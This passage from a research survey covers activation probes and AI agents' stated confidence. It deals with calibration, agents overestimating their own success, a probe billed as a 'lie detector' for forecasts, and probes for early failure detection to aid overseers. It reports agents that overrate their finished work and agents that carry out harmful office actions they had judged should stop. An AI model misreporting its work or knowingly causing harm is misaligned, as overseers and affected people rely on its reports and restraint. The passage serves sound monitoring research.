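| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
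| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Recalibrating the models' stated confidence would not close the gaps in AUROC. But the probe may have been picking up what the model had already written, because its input stops just before the final answer and the models often drafted an answer or a probability earlier in their reasoning. After the researchers removed such cases, only 423 attempts remained for GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe's lead on these was 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so there may be no real lead. For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was 0.110 over 1,747 attempts, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. That model's activations do seem to contain information about the likely outcome that its stated confidence leaves out. The gap might still be due to poor reporting, since a model that gives "90 percent" for nearly everything can't rank cases well, whatever information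 its activations contain.

The team also tested the forecasting model on news sources it had not trained on. The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on both sports questions, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089, and Al Jazeera questions, with 0.140 against 0.178. The probe's ECE on Al Jazeera questions was about three times as high as on familiar questions. Stated confidence on Al Jazeera questions was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.587.

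### Giving stated confidence the same help

Comparing raw stated confidence with a trained probe gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on recorded outcomes. A fairer test first uses those same outcomes to fit a function that adjusts the stated confidence. Researchers mostly use either Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters, or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as stated confidence rises.

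Sarfati and colleagues did neither in the forecasting and GLM tests, where they compared raw stated numbers with raw probe readings. So we can't tell from the ECE figures in those tests whether activations are a better source than words.

In the mathematics test, the researchers did rescale stated confidence, using isotonic regression. The model trained to state calibrated confidence then had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. The probes had been trained on 3,999 problems and were tested on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. The other model, plain Qwen3-8B, stated no confidence, so the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers. Even after rescaling, these had an ECE of 0.270, against 0.083 for the probe. On easier problems like those in the training set, rescaled stated confidence could again have a lower ECE than the probes.

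How much of a raw ECE is only scale? Often nearly all of it. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about well-known and obscure entities with a raw ECE of 0.568. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the answers and tested on the other half, brought it down to 0.008. But a low ECE means little by itself, so it helps to separate the two things that make a forecast good. The Brier score splits up as

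Brier score = reliability − resolution + ō(1 − ō),

where ō is the overall success rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar forecasts, so despite its name a low value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, and it is high when the forecasts sort successes from failures. Rescaling can bring reliability close to zero, but it can't do much for resolution, because it doesn't change which cases come out ahead of which.

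Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this split to small models of the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 questions for which they had every reading, both stated confidence and the probe were well calibrated after rescaling, with reliability of about 0.002 each. Resolution was 0.032 for stated confidence and 0.052 for the probe. With 28 percent of the answers right, ō(1 − ō) is 0.202, so the formula gives

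0.002 − 0.032 + 0.202 = 0.172 for stated confidence,

0.002 − 0.052 + 0.202 = 0.152 for the probe,

within about 0.001 of the Brier scores that Ghosh and colleagues report. All of the probe's advantage came from sorting the cases better. This is the more striking because they had trained it to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree with one another, and not whether an answer would be right.

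*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) may contain the fairest test of the objection. Three models answered each question 100 times, and the test measured how well each method predicted the share of right answers. The model stated its confidence before answering, and both the isotonic regression and the probe learned from the same training questions. The table gives each method's Brier scores (lower is better) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult exam questions.

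| Model | TriviaQA: stated | TriviaQA: rescaled | TriviaQA: probe | GPQA: stated | GPQA: rescaled | GPQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.121 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.146 |

The probe beat rescaled stated confidence on all seven of the study's question sets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, rescaled stated confidence was better on six sets and tied with the probe on the seventh. That model normally reasons before it replies, so it may have worked out some of the answers before stating its confidence, a problem Barkan and colleagues also met on short tasks. The probe used activations from the end of the question, before any reasoning, so part of the gpt-oss-20b result may come from this difference in timing.

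The difference between the two methods can also be so small that an overseer would hardly notice it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports Brier scores, after Platt scaling, of 0.184 for a linear probe and 0.187 for the best confidence score computed from the model's outputs.

### When the questions change

A table for converting stated confidence can be inaccurate on questions unlike those it was fitted on. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe and an isotonic conversion of stated confidence on TriviaQA, where the reasoning model Qwen3-14B was right 73 percent of the time. On new TriviaQA questions, the conversion cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, about as low as the probe's 0.015. They then applied both, unchanged, to three other sets of factual questions, which the model answered correctly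 between 7 and 44 percent of the time. On these sets, the converted confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe's ECE averaged about 0.056.

This result is the strongest reply to the objection about fairness. Both methods were calibrated on the same kind of question. On harder questions, the probe readings fell by roughly the right amount without new labels, but the stated confidence didn't. The activations must have contained information about the new questions' difficulty that the stated confidence didn't reflect and that no conversion fitted on TriviaQA could supply.

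The advantage has limits. All four of those sets ask for short facts, and when Xi and colleagues tried the trivia probe on mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully but its probabilities were inaccurate. Yang and colleagues got a worse result with a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's mathematics problems. It had a Brier score of 0.857 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored 0.311. The model answers only about 3 percent of those questions correctly, so the probe must have given nearly all of its answers a very high chance of being right. An overseer who trains a probe on one kind of job and uses it on another could get probabilities as inaccurate as any the agent states.

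Xi and colleagues also found that the probe mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model, no better than counting how often the model gives each answer. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, the probe's average reading was 0.67. When a model is consistently mistaken, what it says and what a probe reads from its activations are likely to be wrong together, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

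### Wording and cut-offs

Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the question is worded, and rescaling doesn't fix this. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, although all three should put questions in about the same order.

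The scoring rule makes it possible to say what a model ought to do. With probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

points on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that really put its chances at 90 percent or more, and cared about points, would always answer. The models stated at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and among those they still passed 27 percent of the time. Nothing in the set-up rewarded them for overstating their confidence. These are small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and they may not have followed the scoring rule. But anyone who had compared only the stated 90 with a probe reading of 40 might have suspected concealment, when a different form of the same question would have produced a different answer.

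Counting disagreements can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence models stated with how consistently they answered, first sorting cases by whether each score was above or below 0.5. They found 86 cases of low stated confidence with high consistency and only 9 of the reverse. The cut-off produced almost all of this apparent understatement, because stated confidence rarely rose above 0.5 after rescaling in most of the tests. The plain difference between the two scores was centred on zero.

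Agreement between an agent's stated confidence and probe readings can be an artefact of rescaling. In that study, the two were almost unrelated before rescaling, with a correlation of 0.09. After the researchers rescaled each test separately, the correlation across all tests was 0.83, mostly because both measures then reflected which tests were hard. An overseer who reports that probe readings match an agent's stated confidence would need to say whether they match on individual cases or only on the average difficulty of the job.

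### What the "lie detector" detects

Sarfati and colleagues then took 354 questions that came with news articles and removed one article at a time to see how their model's forecasts and reasoning changed. In 460 of the 1,303 resulting comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those 460, or 23 percent, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two attempts at the same prompt. In these cases, the forecast seemed to depend on the removed article, but the written reasoning didn't show it.

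The figure is probably somewhat too high. Each forecast in the comparison is an average over three attempts. If single forecasts scatter by about 10 points, the difference between two such averages scatters by about

10 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 8 points

even when the article makes no difference, so some of the "influential" articles may have had no influence.

In a companion test on 489 questions, the team added a misleading article written by another model. The tested model's reasoning was much more open in this test. It accepted and cited the false evidence on 81 percent of the questions, and discussed the article but rejected it on 15 percent. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

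A probe for correctness followed these changes much more closely than the reasoning text did. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift. For changes in the reasoning text, the correlation was 0.215, measured only in the removal test. The probe and the forecast moved in the same direction 84 percent of the time, and in 79 percent of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same. The paper calls the probe a "lie detector" based on these results.

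A model can leave something out of its reasoning without misreporting its forecast. Suppose that removing an article lowers the stated forecast from 60 to 45 percent and the probe reading from 50 to 40, while the reasoning gives the same grounds as before. The reasoning leaves out something that affected the forecast, but the model states the changed forecast openly. Because the probe reading moves with the stated forecast, it is evidence that the forecast fairly reflects whatever changed inside the model and that the explanation is incomplete. An overseer could find the same omission without a probe by running the question with and without the article and comparing the two stated forecasts.

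To catch a false forecast, a probe's reading would have to change with the evidence while the stated forecast stayed the same. A correlation of 0.565 leaves room for many such cases, and they would be the interesting ones for an overseer, though many would turn out to be noise. The probe may also be partly picking up the forecast as it forms. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It describes a probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B at the first turn of a conversation and not refitted. As the conversation went on, the probe's readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. If a probe tracks the answer the model has settled on, it won't contradict that answer when it is wrong.

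### Before and after the answer

The written reasoning may contain little information about a forecast because the forecast is largely determined before the model writes any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by giving it an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once. Its stated confidence was very similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. On 67 percent of questions, the immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

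Probes on the smaller model are consistent with this. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, their AUROC was already about 0.76, the same as that of the probe covering the whole attempt. For questions like these, it hardly matters whether an overseer takes the readings early or late, because longer reasoning can't supply information missing from the articles in the prompt.

Timing matters more when the work itself can settle the question. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, and on logic problems Claude's fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A later self-forecast is therefore usually better, but not always.

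With five open models, Kale could also train probes at both points. The probes' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than that of stated confidence in all three subjects. Their ECE was also up to 0.20 lower, but Kale compared them with raw stated confidence, so the ECE result is open to the objection about fairness.

Kale then trained a second predictor to match the readings of the late probe, which uses activations from the finished answer. The predictor uses only activations from before the model starts answering. On factual questions its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary early probe and 0.756 for the late probe, so a good part of what the late probe detects was already predictable from the question. Such a predictor would help an overseer decide whether to let an agent begin. It worked within a subject but gave no consistent benefit when Kale trained it in one subject and used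 it in another.

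## What agents say about their own chances of success

A model answers a quiz question in a single attempt, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, change direction halfway and run into problems that weren't apparent from the request. Researchers have asked agents for forecasts about their own work before, during and after doing it. Nearly all of these forecasts are about success at the task, and most of the tasks involve writing code.

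### A hundred coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. The average change is 107 lines across about four files. Three leading models of the time attempted every task, and another instance of each model forecast the result. The table gives the average forecasts, with their AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
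|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was far too high, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62 percent of the forecasts for failed attempts were at least 70 percent, but only 11 percent of those for successful attempts were below 30 percent. The forecasts made after the work had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, all worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50 percent every time.

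For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward. This is odd, because the later forecaster could also see the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer and distracts from how hard the task is. But there were only 22 to 35 successes per model, so the 95 percent intervals are wide. For GPT, they are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Even if timing made no difference, all three models would differ in the same direction at least one time in four.

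The agents' forecasts of their own success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters. GPT's went from 67 to 47 percent over the same stretch, and Gemini's from 87 to 67 percent. This drop, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet", was mostly uninformative because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since the AUROC of its forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

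Of the attempts, 27 percent succeeded, so Claude's estimate of 17 percent three quarters of the way through was too low, and its estimate of 61 percent for finished changes was far too high. The last quarter of the work is unlikely to justify a rise of 44 points. The estimate more likely rose because a tidy finished change looks better than a record full of false starts, whatever the quality of the code.

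### Looking for bugs instead of confirmation

The last column of the table comes from a review prompt that told the model to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. One task required fixing how the Open Library website handles a book identifier, and the proposed change failed. With the ordinary review prompt, the model treated the change as a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. With the bug-hunting prompt, it followed the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave the change a 25 percent chance.

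The new wording lowered the average forecasts by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for all three models. But when most attempts fail, subtracting ten points from every forecast improves calibration even if the reviewers haven't found a single bug. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the forecasts fell for changes that worked and for changes that didn't. The two drops should be equal if the prompt only lowers forecasts across the board, but forecasts for the failed changes should drop further if it helps the model find real faults.

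| Model | Drop for successful changes | Drop for failed changes | AUROC, old wording to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered every forecast, and rescaling the ordinary forecasts worked much better. For Gemini and Claude, the pattern suggests that the search found real faults, though with so few successes neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug hunt also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, so any gain may come from the extra checking that the wording prompted. Even with the bug hunt, the Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, no better than predicting 50 percent every time.

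Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. After the search for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right on 38 percent of those.

### Whose forecast is it?

All these forecasts came from a fresh instance of the model, which did not have the working agent's activations. If a probe on the working agent gives 30 percent and the reviewing instance forecasts 73 percent, the gap is no evidence that the agent is concealing anything, because the two numbers came from different computations.

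In a check on 25 tasks, both reviewers rated GPT's code as more likely to succeed than Gemini's. GPT's estimates averaged 74 percent for its own model's code and 51 percent for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72 percent for its own model's code and 91 percent for GPT's. GPT's code did succeed more often in the main experiment, so the estimates look more like a rough judgment of quality than a bias towards the reviewer's own model.

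Barkan and colleagues had agents estimate their chance of success after each tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of bug fixes in real projects. For most of the ten models, the forecasts didn't improve as the agents got to know each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, gave forecasts that separated successes from failures significantly better after the agent submitted its work than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others.

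The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it started. Their confidence at first climbed faster in runs that would succeed than in runs that would fail, but confidence in the failing runs later caught up. An overseer would have done best to ask about confidence fairly early or after the agent had submitted its answer, since reflecting on that answer raised AUROC again for several of the Sonnet models.

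Claude models grew more confident when they reported on their own work, while fresh instances that read a partial record of the work grew less confident. The two studies used different Claude models, tasks and prompts, and the prompt for the fresh instance mentioned signs of confusion, so who was asked is only one possible cause of the difference. No one seems to have asked both the original agent and a fresh instance the same question about the same run.

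### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. In the contract experiment, a perfect forecaster would accept the half of the contracts it could fulfil and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 saw its own failures but hardly changed its forecasts or choices over nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline about half of the contracts and made money, although its AUROC did not improve.

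Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, because half of them were within the model's ability. Sonnet must have been declining the right ones more often than not, so its forecasts had contained useful information from the start about which tasks to avoid. As long as nearly all of those forecasts were above 50 percent, the model accepted nearly every contract and made little use of that information. An overseer with a record of past results could have used it earlier by setting a higher cut-off.

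### Confidence that arrives with the answer

Agents that search the web can forecast their success at the end of a run much better than the coding results suggest. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on two sets of hard web-search questions and one set of expert exam questions, with eight runs per question and up to 80 tool calls per run. They recorded the confidence the agent stated at each step, from 0 to 100. They also computed four scores from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text, such as how improbable the text was on average and how widely the probabilities were spread over alternatives. For two of the models, they also compared the answers from all eight runs, which is possible only after the runs are over.

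At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any score based on the model's text probabilities. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and even 90 percent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help. The pattern was the same whether the agent stated its confidence alongside the tool call, within its written reasoning or in reply to a separate question.

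Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches as it tried one clue and then another. It rose to 85 percent when the agent opened a page about the right man, and ended at 95. In the early searches, the agent was rating its confidence in approaches it would soon abandon. On the harder English web-search set, 87 percent of runs contained at least one such change. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome just before the last change, and a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

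Halting every run in which the agent's confidence was below 90 percent at the halfway point would catch 96 percent of the failures. But only 64 percent of the halted runs would have failed, barely more than the 62 percent failure rate for all runs. Flagging runs with confidence below 80 percent at the end catches 46 percent of the failures, and 95 percent of the flagged runs have failed. The early check would be even harder to use in practice, because nobody watching a live run knows when it is half over.

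Early forecasts may be more useful when actions have lasting effects. Li and colleagues tested three models on 89 command-line tasks, where a wrong step can change files that later steps depend on. The models' forecasts had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The final scores are far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. One plausible reason is that these agents could run commands and see the output, while the reviewers could only read the code. The models and tasks also differ.

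Part of the 0.85 may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled score can also reflect how far each run has progressed. When Li and colleagues checked calibration, stated confidence at the end of a run still averaged 65 percent, while the success rate was about 31 percent.

### Newer models

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a large test from November 2026 in which ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged finished code written by all ten. To control for difficulty, each wrong piece of code had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request, so knowing that a request was hard could not help. The models gave verdicts rather than probabilities.

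The reviewing models were right 53 percent of the time. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of correct code accepted and the share of wrong code rejected, and the best reviewer's AUROC is at most about 0.58. The older models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues reached 0.51 to 0.58 after finishing the task. Models have become much better at writing code since then, but these results give no evidence that they have become better at spotting their remaining mistakes. Those mistakes may also be harder to spot, because the code had already been tested and submitted as finished.

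The bias towards optimism varies among newer models. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score their own attempts at rebuilding a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than ten points, but it passed about 97 percent of the tests, so it had little room to guess too high. On one program where both Sol and Opus 5 did badly, each guessed about 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

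### Forecasts of time, cost and side effects

Researchers have rarely asked an acting agent to forecast anything except success. In one exception, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents on those tasks in separate sessions.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Share of forecasts too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
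| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |

Sol's forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the real times but were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. In an earlier test, replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed forecasts by 7 to 11 percent, while asking how long a skilled human would take, rather than how long the model would take, made them three to four times longer. Small changes of wording therefore matter less than whose work the question is about, and an overseer could easily leave that unclear.

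*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimate how many tokens a task will use. An agent can be too pessimistic about time but too optimistic about cost and success, so no single correction for overconfidence will work for all three.

Other researchers test whether models can predict what an environment will do next. In *R-WoM* (2025), models controlling a computer were given two similar screens and had to pick the one that followed an action. They were right more than 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Producing the next state is harder than recognising it. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, strong models get only a modest share of non-trivial changes exactly right. They are also less reliable over a whole procedure than over a single step, which matters because an overseer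 usually cares about consequences many steps away. These tests also measure what a model can predict when asked to, and an agent busy with a task may not make the same predictions about its own actions.

The closest thing to a forecast of side effects is in *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 600 office tasks in which an ordinary request would harm someone, but no single page reveals the harm. For example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another says the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. The researchers showed models the pages for each task and asked whether the action should go ahead. Models that reasoned first answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks and only 9 to 15 percent of otherwise identical harmless ones. Yet when the same models did the tasks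 as agents, they carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful actions. They had answered "stop" for 81 to 89 percent of the harmful actions they carried out.

The comparison didn't include the leading proprietary models, which rarely did the harm, partly because several of them left much of the harmless work undone too. The agents also only had to judge facts already written on the pages. They would have had to make a prediction if asked, for example, whether a shortage would develop over the next month.

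Some agents wrote the conflict down in their reasoning before confirming, but the result doesn't show that the rest knowingly did harm, because here too the "stop" answers came from a model that was not doing the task. Zhou and colleagues also interrupted one model's runs on the last page before confirmation and asked the agent itself whether to go ahead. The answer was "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of the harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site's own record, but in only 2 to 14 percent when the fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier. The set-up kept only the two previous screenshots and discarded the reasoning from earlier turns, so by then an agent that hadn't noted the fact in its replies no longer had access to it.

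## What probes recover from agents at work

Coding agents overestimate their chances of success, and the forecasts they make while working do little to separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. The agents' activations might be more informative. Researchers have trained probes on models about to start a task and on agents partway through one, nearly always to predict whether the task will succeed. Many of these probes score well, but a probe can do so by recognising which tasks are hard, which doesn't help an overseer tell whether a particular run is going wrong.

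### Before the work starts

A model that picks its words partly at random can solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore measure how hard a question is for a model by its expected success rate,

s(π, q) = P(an answer to question q is correct | the model samples it with method π),

where π covers how much randomness the model uses and how long it reasons. They estimate it by the share of answers that are right, which is rough when there are few answers. With the five they collected per question from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model they tested, a question with a true rate of 0.9 gets an estimate of 1.0 about 59 percent of the time and 0.8 or less otherwise.

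The model's activations before it starts answering are the same on every attempt at a question, so the probe gives every attempt the same number. That number can estimate how hard the question is for this model, but it can't predict which attempts will succeed.

Such probes recovered how hard human students had found a problem much better than they recovered the model's own success rate. This may be partly because the success-rate labels were rougher, as the student ratings come from far more attempts. Rough labels can't be the whole reason, since the correlation for success rate was still only 0.64 for the two models with 50 answers per question, compared with at least 0.85 for human difficulty.

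GPT-OSS-20B's success became even harder to predict when it reasoned for longer. The success rate and AUROC in the table are for the most common of five answers, averaged over three sets of mathematics questions. The correlations are for school competition problems.

| Reasoning | Questions right | Probe, AUROC | Probe, correlation | Word frequencies, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
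| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal harder for a linear probe to reach. In partial support, a small nonlinear probe raised the AUROC at high reasoning back to 0.76, although the same kind of probe reached a correlation of only 0.11 on the competition problems. But the word-frequency predictor in the last column also declines, which suggests another cause. It uses only the text of the question, which is the same at every reasoning level, so its decline can only come from a change in which questions the model gets right. The questions the model still gets wrong after long reasoning seem to be harder to identify in advance by any method. Even more happens between the prompt and the result when an agent works, so an overseer may learn less from a reading taken before an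 agent starts than from one taken before a model answers a question.

GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve reliably. A long chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model is likely to fail, and its length can't replace a probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to estimate how hard each question was for each model, then sent the question to whichever of five model settings offered the best balance of likely success and cost. On one mathematics set, this matched the best single setting's 92 percent accuracy at about 70 percent lower cost.

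### The first rounds of a run

Once an agent has acted, two runs of the same task differ, and a probe could in principle detect how the current run is going. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in two text environments. In TextCraft, an agent has to make a target item by following several recipes in the right order. In WebShop, it has to search an online shop and buy a product that fits a request. They ran each of three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, 800 times in each environment.

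After each round, the researchers applied a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail. They tested each probe on tasks it had not been trained on. In TextCraft, the AUROC after a single round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 by the third. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance at first and became informative only after the second round.

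A second predictor used only what an outsider could observe, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, how much it had written and how many error messages it had received. This predictor was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only after three or four rounds. Adding its inputs to the probe did not improve the probe's predictions.

Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to stop runs early. They checked each run after each of the first six rounds and set the thresholds so that about 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded passed all the checks. Stopping early cut the generated text by 25 to 60 percent. Losses can add up across checks, so two checks that each let through 98 percent of the runs that would have succeeded may together let through only 96 percent.

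Guaranteeing a survival rate also takes a lot of data. If successful runs survive at a true rate of ρ, the probability that n of them all survive is ρⁿ. Even when all n survive, this rules out only rates below 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence. Guaranteeing a rate of at least 99 percent at that confidence takes 299 successful runs, all of which survive.

The probe's early lead could come from detecting which tasks are hard. These AUROCs compare runs across all tasks, and the agent's activations depend on the whole prompt, whereas the outsider's predictor wasn't given the task. The study doesn't compare the probe with a predictor given only each task's difficulty.

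### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measure these two abilities separately. Pooled AUROC compares every successful run with every failed run in a collection. Within-task AUROC compares only successes and failures of the same task by the same model. If task u has S successes and F failures, and A is the AUROC among those runs alone, then

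within-task AUROC = Σ (S × F × A) / Σ (S × F),

where both sums run over all tasks that have at least one success and one failure.

Their example uses two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task in nine runs and the second in one. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens within each run and gives every run its task's success rate, which is 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second.

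There are ten successes and ten failures in all, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, and a tie counts as half. In the remaining pair, the single failure on the easy task outranks the single success on the hard one. The pooled AUROC is

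(81 + 18 × 0.5)/100 = 0.900.

The predictor gives every run of a task the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.500. The scores reflect which tasks are harder but don't help predict which runs of a given task will fail.

In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task,

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between different tasks).

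In the example w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten runs of each, there are at most nine successful runs of the same task to compare with each failed run, while there may be thousands from other tasks. In one such collection w was about 0.0007. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 1 in that collection, with the comparisons between tasks unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

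The table shows how this affects real scores across about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. The behavioural predictor uses features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the record.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model fails the task, and nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour over 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
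| Behaviour over 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour over 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Behaviour over 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested linear probes on coding runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The probes used activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Their within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn differed clearly from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The method doesn't seem to be at fault, because when the researchers planted a feature that gave away the outcome, the probe found it every time. The researchers could also read from the activations, almost perfectly, which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had been.

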